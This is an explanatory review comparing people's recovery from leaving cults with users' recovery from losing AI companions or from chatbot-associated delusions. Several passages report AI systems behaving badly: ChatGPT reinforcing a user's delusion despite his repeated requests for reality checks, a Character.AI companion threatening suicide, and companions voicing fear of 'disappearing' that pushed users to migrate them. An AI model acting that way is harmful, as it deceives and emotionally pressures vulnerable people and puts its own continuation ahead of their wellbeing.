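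Users who believed they were prophets or secret rescuers resemble former cult members more closely than companion users do. Their role seemed to matter to the whole world, and a set of beliefs explained why. When they lose those beliefs, they also have to reinterpret what they did. Brooks's phone calls made sense only if the threat was real, just as years of preaching may make sense only if Armageddon is coming. A companion user who always knew the companion was software can be heartbroken without having to revise their past in this way.

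Stopping the conversations doesn't necessarily end the belief either. In *Reality Check*, Harrison Dupré quotes a warning that some people no longer need ChatGPT because "they see their delusion in everything". The Swedish participants similarly felt that they were out of the group but not psychologically free of it.

Ebaugh's stages fit Brooks well, although he went through the first three in weeks. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. The turning point came when he consulted Gemini. He has since made his experience part of a public role by supporting others and suing OpenAI. The stages fit James less well, because he was still convinced of his mission when he came across Brooks's story. We can't learn much from either man about people who would rather forget the experience.

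People leaving a chatbot delusion have usually been in it for less time than former cult members were in their groups. Hadding and colleagues' participants had been members for an average of 16 years, while Brooks's delusion lasted three weeks. In the 84 reports to Morrin and colleagues that gave a duration, the median was four months. Most people leaving a delusion are therefore more like someone who joined a group as an adult and left quickly, and their friends can still remember what they were like before.

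The second is illness. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, explain that psychiatrists in one tradition see psychosis itself as a change in a person's relation to self and world. So losing a mission may be only part of why someone feels unlike themselves. Tan had had a similar but milder breakdown before. He had also gone several days without sleep and taken cannabis shortly before going into hospital, although he believes ChatGPT played a central part.

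Most adult users probably keep their jobs, families and other roles throughout. James still had a job and friends, and Tan went back to finish his exams. Morrin and colleagues analysed reports from people seeking to report harm, and even there, 17% of reports mentioned losing a job and 33% the breakdown of a relationship. The true figures for that group could be higher, because nobody asked every respondent about every outcome. Relatives, partners and friends reported isolation in 84% of cases, whereas users reported it in 31%. But among chatbot users in general, the rates are likely to be far lower.

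Some people do lose much of their earlier life. Joe Alary, a 57-year-old from Toronto, believed he was helping ChatGPT build an advanced "AI brain". He lost tens of thousands of dollars and became estranged from his family and friends, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Research on former members probably applies better to him than to someone who returns to the same job and friends. Teenagers may be another exception, because they have had less time to form an identity that doesn't involve the chatbot.

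## Whom do people stop trusting afterwards?

People who lose a worldview have to decide whom to believe while they build another. Former members often say they find it hard to trust. They may mean that they doubt their own judgement, are wary of other people, or no longer expect institutions such as churches and companies to treat them fairly. These problems don't always occur together. A man who has left a strict church may have close friends and still be unable to choose a flat without asking one of them.

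### What the scales for former members measure

*Consecuencias psicosociales del abuso psicológico en grupos* (Antelo González, 2021) presents the Inventory of Psychosocial Difficulties in survivors of Abusive Groups, a questionnaire that Antelo González developed with Omar Saldaña and other colleagues. People rate how strongly they experienced each of 32 problems at some point after leaving the group, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

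The researchers gave it to 855 English-speaking former members of many kinds of groups, three-quarters of them in the United States. They classed 542 as victims of group psychological abuse, based on a separate questionnaire about what the group had done to them. They looked for a comparison group among former members of organisations such as fraternities, the Boy Scouts and Catholic groups.

| Dimension | Items | Example | Average, abused (542) | Average, not abused (313) |
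|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional difficulties | 9 | "Anger toward the group for having manipulated and controlled me" | 2.58 | 0.30 |
| Cognitive difficulties | 9 | "Difficulties in making my own decisions" | 2.31 | 0.32 |
| Relational difficulties | 9 | "Difficulties in establishing new relationships" | 2.44 | 0.42 |
| Problematic behaviours | 5 | "Sleeping problems" | 1.90 | 0.24 |

Some of this gap comes from the wording, since a former Scout would be unlikely to report anger at having been manipulated. But the gap is nearly as large on the relational items, none of which mentions manipulation. The researchers recruited some participants through victims' associations and health professionals, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for former members in general.

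The inventory has items on decisions and new relationships, but none directly about trusting people and none about institutions. An earlier Spanish scale does include an item on trust. In *Development and validation of a measure of emotional distress in survivors*, Saldaña, Antelo and colleagues (2019) gave its 18 statements to 413 people who had experienced abuse in a group, and Antelo González reprints the results. On the same scale from 0 to 4, anger at the group for controlling them averaged 2.86, irritation at not having spotted the manipulation averaged 2.80, and fear of never being able to trust people again averaged only 1.69.

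These former members were therefore about as annoyed with themselves for being fooled as angry with the group for fooling them. The lower score for trust in others is harder to interpret because the statement is extreme. Someone can be wary of every new acquaintance without expecting to feel that way forever.

Clinicians rate both problems as common. For the same thesis, 38 experts judged how often former members experience each of 20 difficulties, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Relationship difficulties averaged 4.11. Difficulties with decisions averaged 4.03, and the researchers define these partly as distrust of one's own ability to assess situations. These experts mostly see people who seek help. Their clients may also have become distrustful before they left, since some groups teach members that outsiders are dangerous.

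Professionals may sometimes worsen former members' self-doubt. The 232 Italian psychologists surveyed for *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* mainly described members as vulnerable and suggestible. A former member who already suspects that something is wrong with them could easily take that as confirmation.

### Betrayal by someone a person depends on

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd developed betrayal trauma theory to explain why people sometimes fail to notice or remember mistreatment. A child with an abusive parent still needs that parent for food and care, which the parent might stop providing if the child fully recognised the abuse and withdrew or fought back. The child may therefore stay unaware of the betrayal. This can last as long as the victim depends on the person responsible, according to the University of Oregon's *What is a Betrayal Trauma?*

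Freyd expected amnesia to be more likely the greater the betrayal, according to a review of her book *Betrayal Trauma*. That claim is controversial, and many former cult members remember their groups all too well. The more modest claim that dependence makes it harder to recognize mistreatment seems easier to apply to them. A member whose home, job and marriage all depend on a leader's approval has strong reasons not to conclude that the leader is a fraud.

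The theory also predicts later trouble with trust. Gobin and Freyd, in *The Impact of Betrayal Trauma on the Tendency to Trust*, argue that survivors are more likely to misjudge whom to trust, which can get in the way of intimacy and expose them to further abuse. They may trust too little or too much. Antelo González and her colleagues similarly attribute former members' relationship difficulties to a tendency towards either dependence or distrust. Gobin and Freyd wrote about early abuse by people close to the victim, so their argument probably applies best to people who grew up in a group.

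Respondents to Gasde's survey judged their church far more harshly after leaving than they thought they would have when they joined. Solomon would attribute this to the influence of the church's critics. Freyd's betrayal trauma theory suggests instead that respondents could safely recognise the abuse only once they no longer needed the church. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing members who relied on a group for housing and income with members who had their own homes and jobs, but nobody seems to have done this. If Freyd is right, the more dependent members should recognise abuse later, even if none of the members ever meet a critic.

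The theory fits chatbot users less well because few of them need a companion in the way a child needs a parent. Freyd also includes institutions that betray people who depend on them, but the theory seems to fit users' relationship with a chatbot company poorly too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users depended on the company to bring it back, yet many immediately accused the company of betrayal.

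### How a lost companion became a claim about rights

Lai's study of the #Keep4o protest is also the best evidence on what users thought of the company. Lai used lists of phrases to test whether posts about losing a choice were more likely to mention rights, consent or having a say.

Users could previously select GPT-4o from a menu. If OpenAI had kept that menu when it added GPT-5, people who disliked the new model could have ignored it. Instead, the company made the decision for them, and the complaints turned to who was entitled to decide. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one user, who called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. The demand for choice suited both people mourning a companion and people who had lost a tool for their business.

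Lai sorted the posts by how strongly they described the loss of choice:

| Language about losing a choice | Posts | Mentioned rights | Expressed grief, attachment or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Said that a choice had gone | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Described coercion, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described coercion were much more likely to mention rights, but not much more likely to mention grief or attachment. This suggests that the rights claims were more than expressions of heartbreak.

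Lai concludes that the removal of choice was a "key catalyst" for the protest, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The jump is based on 16 of 31 posts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the whole collection, so a handful of people could have produced it. Someone who says a company "forced" a change on them is also close to complaining about rights, even though Lai kept the two lists of phrases separate. By calculation, about 210 of the 232 posts that mentioned rights did not explicitly mention losing a choice. The phrase lists missed many relevant posts, which may explain part of this. The posts still make it plausible that removing the choice angered users, but it is unclear how much of the protest this explains.

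### Why users blame the company and spare the companion

Lai's collection included 598 replies, of which 231 were addressed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and 60 to the company's account. At least some were plainly accusations, such as one user's "This feels cruel, Sam." Another user defended the replacement model, asking people "please don't hate the 5" and blaming OpenAI's greed instead.

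The simplest explanation is that these users were right, since the company chose to withdraw the model and the companion had no say. Many also felt that the companion had been on their side. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, reports on a workshop with 13 researchers, one of whom observed that people tend to believe an AI persona cares for them specifically. It also cites earlier research on Replika users who felt obliged to look after their companions. Someone who feels responsible for a companion will probably see it as another victim of the company. Blaming the company also lets users keep their good memories of the companion.

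Former cult members often can't divide the blame neatly, because the leader they loved may also have made the decisions that hurt them. To blame the couple who led her group, Star Spider had to accept that people who had once seemed to love her had also harmed her. Some former members may avoid accepting this by blaming a leader's deputies or themselves.

Some users blame the chatbot itself. One of the protesters accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions". The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself seems to have lost trust in chatbots as well as in one company. Users seem least likely to blame a companion when someone else made the decision that caused the harm.

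Anger at a company is also different from a lasting loss of trust. One protester offered to forgive OpenAI if it kept GPT-4o forever, and another thanked the company for bringing it back. Campaigning to change a company's decision makes sense only if people think the company might listen. Users who had given up on OpenAI may have left without posting. The study also ended six months before the company permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

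### Self-doubt after a delusion

People leaving an AI-associated delusion can't easily excuse the chatbot, because it encouraged the false belief. They also have to live with having believed it. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much these people doubt their own judgement afterwards, so the evidence is a few personal accounts, such as that of Allan Brooks, who called himself a fool.

Brooks had tried to be careful, but he kept checking the belief with the chatbot that was reinforcing it. Members of high-demand groups can make the same mistake when they take their doubts to the leader. The fairer conclusion is that a check needs to come from an independent source, but someone in this position might conclude that even their attempts at caution are worthless. Brooks eventually found an independent source, so his judgement also helped him get out.

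Some self-doubt is useful after a delusion. Anthony Tan had had a breakdown before, and a person with that history has good reason to distrust a sudden feeling of special insight. Self-doubt becomes harmful when it spreads to ordinary decisions, such as whether to take a job or trust a friend. The inventory for former members could help detect this, because its items on making decisions and controlling one's thoughts would need little rewording. But in someone recovering from psychosis, a high score might reflect the illness more than lost trust.

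The people who give these accounts no longer hold the belief. Someone who still holds it has no reason to doubt their own judgement, and may instead distrust the relatives and doctors who disagree.

### Do people return to human support?

Former members usually need other people's help, even when they are wary of others. *Consecuencias psicosociales del abuso psicológico en grupos* reports a survey of 499 people who had experienced group psychological abuse. Those who had experienced more severe abuse tended to function less well socially, and people who functioned less well tended to be more distressed. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the link between social functioning and distress may partly exist because distressed people withdraw.

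A chatbot user can avoid having to trust people by finding another chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. Its main evidence is a study conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

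Among people assigned to talk about personal matters, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. However, people in a crisis may not do what they say they would prefer.

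The study can't show what happens when people stop, because participants gave their final answers after a month of daily conversations and none had lost a companion. Shi and colleagues reason that good experiences improve people's opinion of AI support, especially because it is always available. By the same reasoning, an ending could lower that opinion, since a user whose companion changed overnight has learned that it was less dependable than it seemed.

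Other evidence is mixed. Some users try to rebuild the same companion elsewhere. Teenagers who drifted away from Character.AI as their social lives picked up may have found human company before they left. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in their title that "AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction", but giving up AI in general is different from losing a companion one loves. Cheong and colleagues worry that people who get used to confiding without risk may become less willing to open up to others. The concern is reasonable, but it came from a workshop discussion, and they had no data on people who had stopped.

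Turning back to people for support may also be awkward for users who kept the chatbot relationship secret, because they have to explain it before anyone can comfort them.

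## Does it matter who ends the relationship, and how suddenly?

One person may leave a group after a year of doubts, while another is taken away by strangers her parents hired. Both lose their friends and routines, but only the first chose to leave. Similarly, some chatbot users delete a companion, while others find that an update has changed it. The evidence partly supports the idea that people cope better when they choose the ending, but people who leave in different ways were often different to begin with.

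### Leaving alone, with counselling or by force

*The cult withdrawal syndrome* (Lewis and Bromley, 1987) compared former cult members who had left on their own with those who had gone through exit counselling or deprogramming. In exit counselling, counsellors discuss the group with a member who is free to walk out. People being deprogrammed were usually not free to leave. The survey of 154 former members covered seven symptoms that critics had blamed on cults: "floating" or altered states, nightmares, amnesia, hallucinations or delusions, violent outbursts, suicidal or self-destructive tendencies, and being unable to stop mental rhythms such as chanting.

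| How they left | People | Reported at least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 89 | 27% |
| Exit counselling | 29 | 76% |
| Deprogramming | 36 | 89% |

More than half of the deprogrammed people reported over three of the seven symptoms, and 30% reported all of them. Symptoms were mostly unrelated to how long people had been members. This is some evidence against the group having caused the symptoms, because longer exposure should usually do more harm. But the people a group harms most may also leave soonest, which could hide such an effect.

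*Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* linked negative attitudes to contact with the anti-cult movement. It also had 154 respondents and shares an author, James Lewis, so it probably used the same survey. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence.

Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. He found them through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States, and through other participants. When asked how they felt about their time in the group, 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% felt angry. Many still felt affection for people they had known there. But for a few, "wiser" meant salvaging something from what they considered a mistake.

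Wright's participants generally left for one of four reasons. Some had more contact with the outside world. Some formed a close relationship with one person that competed with their commitment to the group. Others saw that the group was failing to transform the world as promised, or that it did not live up to its own ideals. Wright compared leaving to divorce. He interviewed no deprogrammed members, so his results can't show that deprogrammed members fare worse.

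Another survey found the opposite of what Lewis and Bromley found. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman questioned 400 former members and found that deprogrammed people recovered in 14 months on average, compared with 24 for everyone else. This group also reported less than half as many long-term effects. In a later analysis of 353 of the respondents, the deprogrammed people reported less depression, loneliness and guilt.

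Differences in how the studies recruited former members may explain the contradiction. Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, notes that samples drawn from organisations critical of cults contain more people who went through deprogramming or exit counselling. Deprogrammed people may routinely come into contact with these organisations, whereas people who left on their own may contact them mainly when they are struggling. A survey of these contacts would then make leaving on one's own look worse than it is. In Conway and Siegelman's later analysis, 73% of respondents had gone through deprogramming, compared with 23% in Lewis and Bromley's survey.

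People who leave without help are probably the majority. The British sociologist James Beckford estimated that about three-quarters of the Unification Church's recruits in Britain left within a year. But in a 1992 study of 110 former members, most of them clients at the Wellspring treatment centre, only 23% had walked away on their own. The ways clinicians' clients left are therefore not typical of former members as a whole.

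### Did the forced exit cause the symptoms?

Lewis and Bromley argue that symptoms of the withdrawal syndrome, though blamed on the group, partly reflect how people left it. Being held captive during a forced exit could itself cause symptoms, or, as Solomon proposed, people may learn from a group's critics to see themselves as damaged.

The table fits Solomon's explanation better. The largest difference is between people who left on their own and people who had exit counselling, which did not involve holding anyone captive. The difference between exit counselling and deprogramming is much smaller and, with only 65 people in the two groups, could easily be due to chance. If the way people left did cause many of the symptoms, force may not have been the main reason.

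But people who were pulled out by others may already have differed from those who left on their own. Parents are more likely to hire a counsellor for a daughter who has stopped sleeping than for one who seems content. People who leave on their own have also usually begun to lose interest in the group, while a deprogrammed member may have been a firm believer the week before.

A little direct evidence supports this reply. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (Ungerleider and Wellisch, 1979) examined 50 current and former cult members who had contacted the researchers about deprogramming. It divided them into four groups: members who feared deprogramming, members who had gone back after it, people who had left after it, and people who had left without it. The groups differed in how long people had been in the cult and in whether their parents were still married.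 Deprogramming might explain the first difference, since it can cut membership short, but it is unlikely to explain the second. However, only 17 of the 50 had left, so the study provides little evidence about how people who left after deprogramming differed from those who left without it.

Other evidence suggests that former members can be distressed after leaving even if they were never held captive, though captivity may add to the distress. Beckford interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain. Most of those who had left without deprogramming described "floating", and nearly all the interviewees had nightmares or other disturbing experiences. Many felt confused, ashamed or listless, often for six months or more.

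The argument about deprogramming grew into a dispute about whether researchers should believe former members at all. Kent and Swanson (2017) criticise sociologists who dismissed former members' accounts as "atrocity tales". They single out Lewis, who in 1989 called such accounts "untrustworthy descriptions" of the groups. In 1993, Lewis wrote to the editors of a forthcoming article on the Children of God, objecting that it relied on hostile former members. Kent wrote that article, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the dispute. But their criticism is fair, because a link between negative attitudes and contact with critics does not show that any particular account is false.

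Two researchers whom Kent and Swanson discuss took a more sensible middle position. Beckford thought it indefensible to rely only on former members for information about a group, but "equally indefensible to deny that their accounts can tell us anything interesting". Marybeth Ayella argued that current and former members both give accounts shaped by the people around them now, which applies to contented former members as much as to angry ones. Lewis reported in *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* that former members of two other groups had generally positive attitudes, but someone who still has friends in a group also has a reason to describe it kindly.

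A chatbot user whose companion disappears in an update is probably more like an expelled member than a deprogrammed one. The user and the expelled member may both want to stay, but the organisation decides otherwise, whereas a deprogrammed member leaves because outsiders object to the group. Some of the ten former members whom Mallett interviewed had left because of pressure from inside the group, a reason that earlier research had seldom reported. None of the surveys above compares expelled members with people who chose to leave, although that would be the most useful comparison here.

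### How users explain an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, also used their collection of forum posts to study how chatbot users make sense of different endings. About 84% of the usable posts came from the Character.AI forum and 13% from the Replika forum.

The researchers analysed about 800 posts by hand. They started with 200 random ones from the language model's selection, then added batches of roughly 100, including some posts chosen because they might contradict the emerging categories. They stopped when two batches in a row produced nothing new. This method, called grounded theory, is good for finding the range of reactions but can't show how common each one is.

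Their main idea is the "user-companion-infrastructure triangle". Users often see themselves, the companion, and the infrastructure (the software and the company that runs it) as three separate parties. One user described a memory upgrade as something the companion wanted "for her own sake". Another wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Some users also distinguished their companion from the ordinary chatbot, which they felt kept interrupting.

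The researchers describe endings along four dimensions:

- **Human-like framing:** whether the user gives the companion a name and calls it "he" or "she", or treats it as a tool
- **Perceived finality:** whether the user thinks the loss is reversible
- **Where the change is located:** in the platform, in the companion, in both as a single thing, or in the user's own decision
- **Who started it:** the user, the company, or outside circumstances such as a lost phone.

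They combine these into seven common patterns. The table below simplifies their labels.

| How the user sees the ending | Human-like framing | Emotion | Reversible? | Usual response listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has trapped or damaged the companion | Strong | Intense | Yes | Repair attempts |
| The companion has died | Strong | Intense | No | Repair attempts |
| A tool has a fault | Mild | Moderate | Yes | Repair attempts |
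| The company made the companion break up with the user | Strong | Intense | Yes | Repair attempts |
| The companion chose to break up | Strong | Moderate to intense | Unclear | Repair attempts or moving on |
| The user ended a close relationship | Strong | Intense | Unclear | Repair attempts |
| The user deleted a chatbot they weren't close to | Mild | Mild | Unclear | Repair attempts |

Users can therefore experience the same update as a fault, a break-up or a death. The words they use can also be misleading. Some who said their companion had died did not think the loss was permanent, and one said they had partly managed to "reincarnate" theirs on Gemini.

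### Repair attempts

According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who think a loss is reversible often get stuck trying to reverse it. For example, a user might paste old conversations into a new chat and get a few replies that sound right. When the companion then says something out of character, the user adds more detail and tries again. The user can keep doing this because a partial success makes the next attempt seem promising and no failure proves that the companion has gone for good.

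One user kept archives of conversations, letters and memories and repeatedly used them to bring back a companion, knowing the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain", so understanding the problem evidently wasn't enough to solve it. Sophie, the former Jehovah's Witness who tried five times to get reinstated, was also trying to reverse a loss, but she had to wait for elders to decide, while a chatbot user can try again within seconds.

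The evidence that believing a loss is reversible causes these loops is weaker than it looks. The researchers often learned that someone held this belief because the person was asking how to fix the loss, so they were inferring the belief partly from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The cause could also run the other way, since people who miss a companion most may find it hardest to accept that it has gone.

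Users who refuse to accept a chatbot's removal are sometimes right to hope it will return. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it in August 2025. Attempts to restore the relationship seem more clearly harmful when they go on for months, crowd out other activities and keep making the person miserable.

### Moving a companion to another service

Some users respond to an unwelcome change by moving the companion to another model. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* examined this through 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, gathered in late 2025. Participants described copying stored memories and personality instructions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Many had kept long records of the relationship, sometimes in Google Docs, partly so they could restore the companion if something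 went wrong.

The results were mixed. One participant accepted that his companion "would be a little bit different" after the move. Another said that hers, now on Grok, "still says all the same things" but was perhaps "a little less poetic". Several doubted that a companion moved this way would still be the same one.

Some companions also produced messages that encouraged the move. One companion's messages described being "afraid of disappearing", and another's expressed panic. The researchers think this probably motivated users to act. Such messages could make an ending much harder to accept, because the user may feel responsible for rescuing the companion as well as sad about losing it.

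The study found that model changes rarely ended these relationships. This is probably true of its participants but may not be true of users in general. The researchers recruited mainly through communities for people with AI companions, and someone who gave up their companion after an update would have less reason to stay in such a community. A few participants preferred GPT-5, including one who found it "not overblown".

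Moving a companion to another service can help someone settle down again if they accept that it is slightly different. It can also start another round of attempts to fix it. Former members of high-demand groups have no close equivalent, because they can join another group but can't take a copy of the old one with them.

### Do endings that users choose bring more closure?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that who ends the relationship and how suddenly it ends both matter. They report that users who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on, asked for less help with repairs and wrote about the past in a more settled way.

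The examples are persuasive as individual stories. One user worked with a separate, non-romantic AI assistant to set rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. Another had realised they were transgender while talking to a companion and gained the confidence to come out. This user found ending the relationship painful but did so because they wanted to live more fully offline.

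However, the paper's own table of patterns suggests the opposite. It lists repair attempts as the usual response to both kinds of endings that users chose. According to the text, people who end a relationship themselves know that it is final, but the table describes the finality of these endings as ambiguous. The table lists moving on only for the pattern in which the companion seems to have broken up with the user.

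The table may contain a mistake. Six of its seven entries for the usual response are identical, including the one for companions that users thought had died, even though according to the text those users tended towards acceptance. The paper gives no counts that would show whether the text or the table is right. The researchers also say that endings chosen by users were less common in the posts they studied, so the claim about closure probably rests on relatively few cases.

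Even if the text is right, choosing to end the relationship may not be what helped. Users who end one have often already noticed that it is harming them or found something they want more, as have people who walk out of a high-demand group. People may also be more likely to write a farewell post when quitting is going well. The married man who chose to delete his role-play app because he loved his family still felt "broken".

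### Teenagers trying to quit

A decision to quit can also be easy to reverse. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* shows this in 318 posts from 291 accounts on the Character.AI forum. The writers said they were 13 to 17, and they posted between January 2023 and April 2025, before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. The researchers searched for words related to addiction, attachment and quitting, so they would have missed most teenagers who used the app happily or stopped without difficulty.

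| What the post described | Posts |
|---|---|
| Realising that the app was doing harm | 40 |
| Asking for advice on how to quit | 36 |
| Being upset or frustrated by updates | 22 |
| Using the app less because of new social contact | 18 |
| Stopping because the app had become too censored | 17 |
| Quitting and then returning | 15 |
| Still thinking about the app after quitting | 5 |

The numbers are counts of posts that mentioned each theme, not of successful attempts to quit. The most common reason for wanting to stop was realising how much the app had taken over, but people who realised this often asked for help rather than stopping outright. One teenager had deleted the app countless times and always reinstalled it when feeling low. Another had stayed away but thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for abandoning them.

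Teenagers who found other company often described an easier ending. Some started spending more time with friends and noticed that their urge to use the app had faded, sometimes without having decided to quit. One stopped role-playing romances after getting a boyfriend. This resembles Wright's finding that a close relationship with one person could draw members away from a group. In both cases, having other relationships may matter more than who ended things. But people may also find it easier to make friends once they have begun to lose interest.

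The changes Character.AI imposed affected teenagers in very different ways. Some mourned characters the company had removed, and one wrote about crying because a favourite was unavailable. A few tried similar apps, but one still missed the original. Others left because the stricter filters irritated them, including one who complained that even hugs were getting blocked. Making a chatbot less appealing can therefore help some people stop using it while distressing others, which counts against a simple rule that imposed endings are worse.

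### Gradual and sudden endings

An ending can be sudden because there is little warning, because the change happens overnight, or because the person has had no time to prepare emotionally. These don't always occur together. Most of the people Beckford interviewed had doubted the Unification Church for a long time but left on impulse, perhaps after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. Their leaving probably looked sudden to their friends in the church. A deprogrammed member, in contrast, might have had neither warning nor doubts.

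Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations and arrange to see friends, but it does not prevent grief. Some of Soulmate's users were deeply distraught despite having a few days' warning. Notice can also cause dread. One teenager who expected an update was afraid to sleep in case a chatbot "lover" was gone by morning, and pleaded with it not to leave.

The people who drifted away from Character.AI or a high-demand group seem to have had a fairly easy time, but this is weak evidence that gradual endings are better. They drifted because something else in their lives was going well or because the attachment was already fading. Someone who still depends on a companion might find its slow withdrawal much harder.

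Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that companies phase out models and features gradually, but they have not tested this. Their own account of repair attempts suggests that a slow withdrawal might give users longer to believe they can save the companion, especially if the company has reversed a decision before. A fixed and credible end date might help. If so, a sudden ending that is clearly final could be easier to accept than a slow one that seems negotiable, though this is only a guess.

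No trial seems to have compared gradual and sudden endings for members of high-demand groups or for chatbot users. Randomly choosing how people leave a high-demand group would be unethical and probably impossible. A trial with chatbot users would be much more practical, because companies already decide when each user loses access to a model. A company already planning to retire a model could randomly give users two weeks' or two months' notice, and let half of each group choose their own final day. Researchers could then measure grief, repair attempts and contact with other people over the following year. This would test the effects of longer notice and of having a choice separately, which none of the existing studies can do.

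## What helps people recover?

Many former members get better without professional help. Most of the people in Galanter's study of the Unification Church had not sought any, yet as a group they eventually did about as well as people who had never joined. This makes treatments hard to judge, because someone who feels better six months after therapy might have felt better anyway.

### Getting people out

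Deprogramming and exit counselling aim mainly to persuade a member to leave. Deprogrammers assumed that a group had taken away its members' ability to think for themselves. They isolated a member from the group, sometimes after abducting them, and argued for days about its leader and teachings until the member gave in. They were using captivity and pressure to change someone's beliefs, which is what they accused the groups of doing.

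Deprogramming declined in the 1990s, partly because it had become legally dangerous. In 1995, an American jury awarded nearly $5 million to Jason Scott, a Pentecostal whom deprogrammers had abducted and held. The Cult Awareness Network, one of the defendants, went bankrupt soon afterwards.

Exit counselling largely replaced deprogramming. The counsellor gives the member information that the group has kept from them, explains common persuasion techniques and lets them decide whether to leave. Members may still feel pressure from their relatives, but they can end the conversation.

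Martin, Langone and colleagues (1992) summarise two early studies. In a 1984 survey of parents who had attempted a deprogramming, 63% of the attempts ended with the child leaving the group. A quarter of those who returned to the group later left on their own. In the second study, an outpatient service reported success in about two-thirds of 17 cases, but it counted some clients as successes because they had tackled a problem more serious than their involvement in the group.

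Neither study compared these members with similar people whose families did nothing. Since many members leave within a year or two anyway, some of those counted as successes would probably have left without help. The studies also measured whether people left, not whether they recovered.

### Explaining what the group did

Teaching former members about manipulation is meant to reduce self-blame. A woman who gave a group her savings may think she was stupid. A counsellor might show her that the group asked for small sums first, praised her for giving and made her feel guilty when she hesitated. Once she sees how each step led to the next, she may judge herself less harshly and recognise the same tactics elsewhere. West and Martin also expected "floating", the abrupt switching between two states of mind, to become less common as former members learned more about their group.

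Solomon's objection, that critics teach former members to see themselves as brainwashed, applies to this kind of education. It is strongest when a counsellor relies on a ready-made theory such as "brainwashing", a term that *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* also criticises as imprecise. A counsellor can reduce the risk by first asking what happened, and then discussing particular tactics instead of a general theory of mind control. The counsellor should also accept that some former members may conclude their group was mostly harmless.

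### The Wellspring study

Wellspring, the American treatment centre whose clients appeared in earlier comparisons, combined education with therapy and rest. Clients came voluntarily and usually stayed for two weeks in a quiet rural area. Each day they had four to six hours of workshops and individual and group counselling, with time left for hiking or swimming. Most of the staff were former cult members.

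The programme began with an explanation of how each client's group had influenced them. Counsellors then helped clients grieve for lost friends, careers and ideals, and decide what they now believed. Many clients had for years used religion to understand the world, so some wanted to return to an earlier faith or find a new one.

Martin and colleagues studied 111 clients, who were 27 years old on average and had spent an average of 3.6 years in their groups. On arrival, clients took the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory, a questionnaire about personality and psychiatric symptoms. On each scale, 35 is the typical score for people without psychiatric problems, 60 is typical for psychiatric patients, and 75 or more suggests a disorder. About six months after the programme, 66 of them took it again.

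| Scale | Average before | Average after | Scored 75 or more before | Scored 75 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent personality | 72 | 52 | 58% | 28% |
| Anxiety | 74 | 59 | 52% | 27% |
| Dysthymia (lasting low mood) | 69 | 55 | 48% | 25% |
| Somatoform (physical complaints linked to distress) | 69 | 62 | 36% | 19% |
| Histrionic personality | 62 | 69 | 33% | 43% |
| Narcissistic personality | 58 | 64 | 16% | 31% |

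These are large improvements in anxiety, mood and dependence. The researchers also see the higher histrionic and narcissistic scores as a good sign, because people who recover often become more confident and expressive. Other treatment studies have found the same rise, so this interpretation is plausible, but it means the researchers count falls in some scores and rises in others as progress.

The main weakness is the lack of a randomised control group. Clients probably arrived when they were feeling especially bad, and people in that state tend to improve whatever they do. They also had six more months to find friends, work and somewhere to live. Another 45 clients did not complete the follow-up. They had similar initial scores to those who did, but they may have improved less. Paul Martin, the lead researcher, also directed Wellspring.

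Martin and colleagues argue that clients' dependence dropped too sharply to have been a long-standing trait. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that Wellspring caused the drop. If a group makes people temporarily dependent, that dependence might also wear off at home.

### The FOCUS comparison

The researchers also tested 13 former members at a workshop run by FOCUS, a support network. They expected this group to be in better shape than Wellspring's clients, who had sought treatment. But the FOCUS group had higher average scores for anxiety (81 against 76) and low mood (74 against 72). Its average was clearly lower only for dependence (56 against 72).

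Martin and colleagues suggest that more former members may need treatment than most people realise. That is possible, but people who attend a workshop for former members are also seeking a kind of help, so their scores are weak evidence about those who stay away. The study included only 13 people, so it could have missed a substantial difference.

The FOCUS members can't serve as a control group because the researchers tested them only once. A second test six months later would have given some idea of how much people improve without Wellspring. FOCUS members who had been out of their groups longer tended to be less dependent. The researchers mention this to show that Wellspring's teaching alone did not explain its clients' falling scores, but it also suggests that dependence may fade with time.

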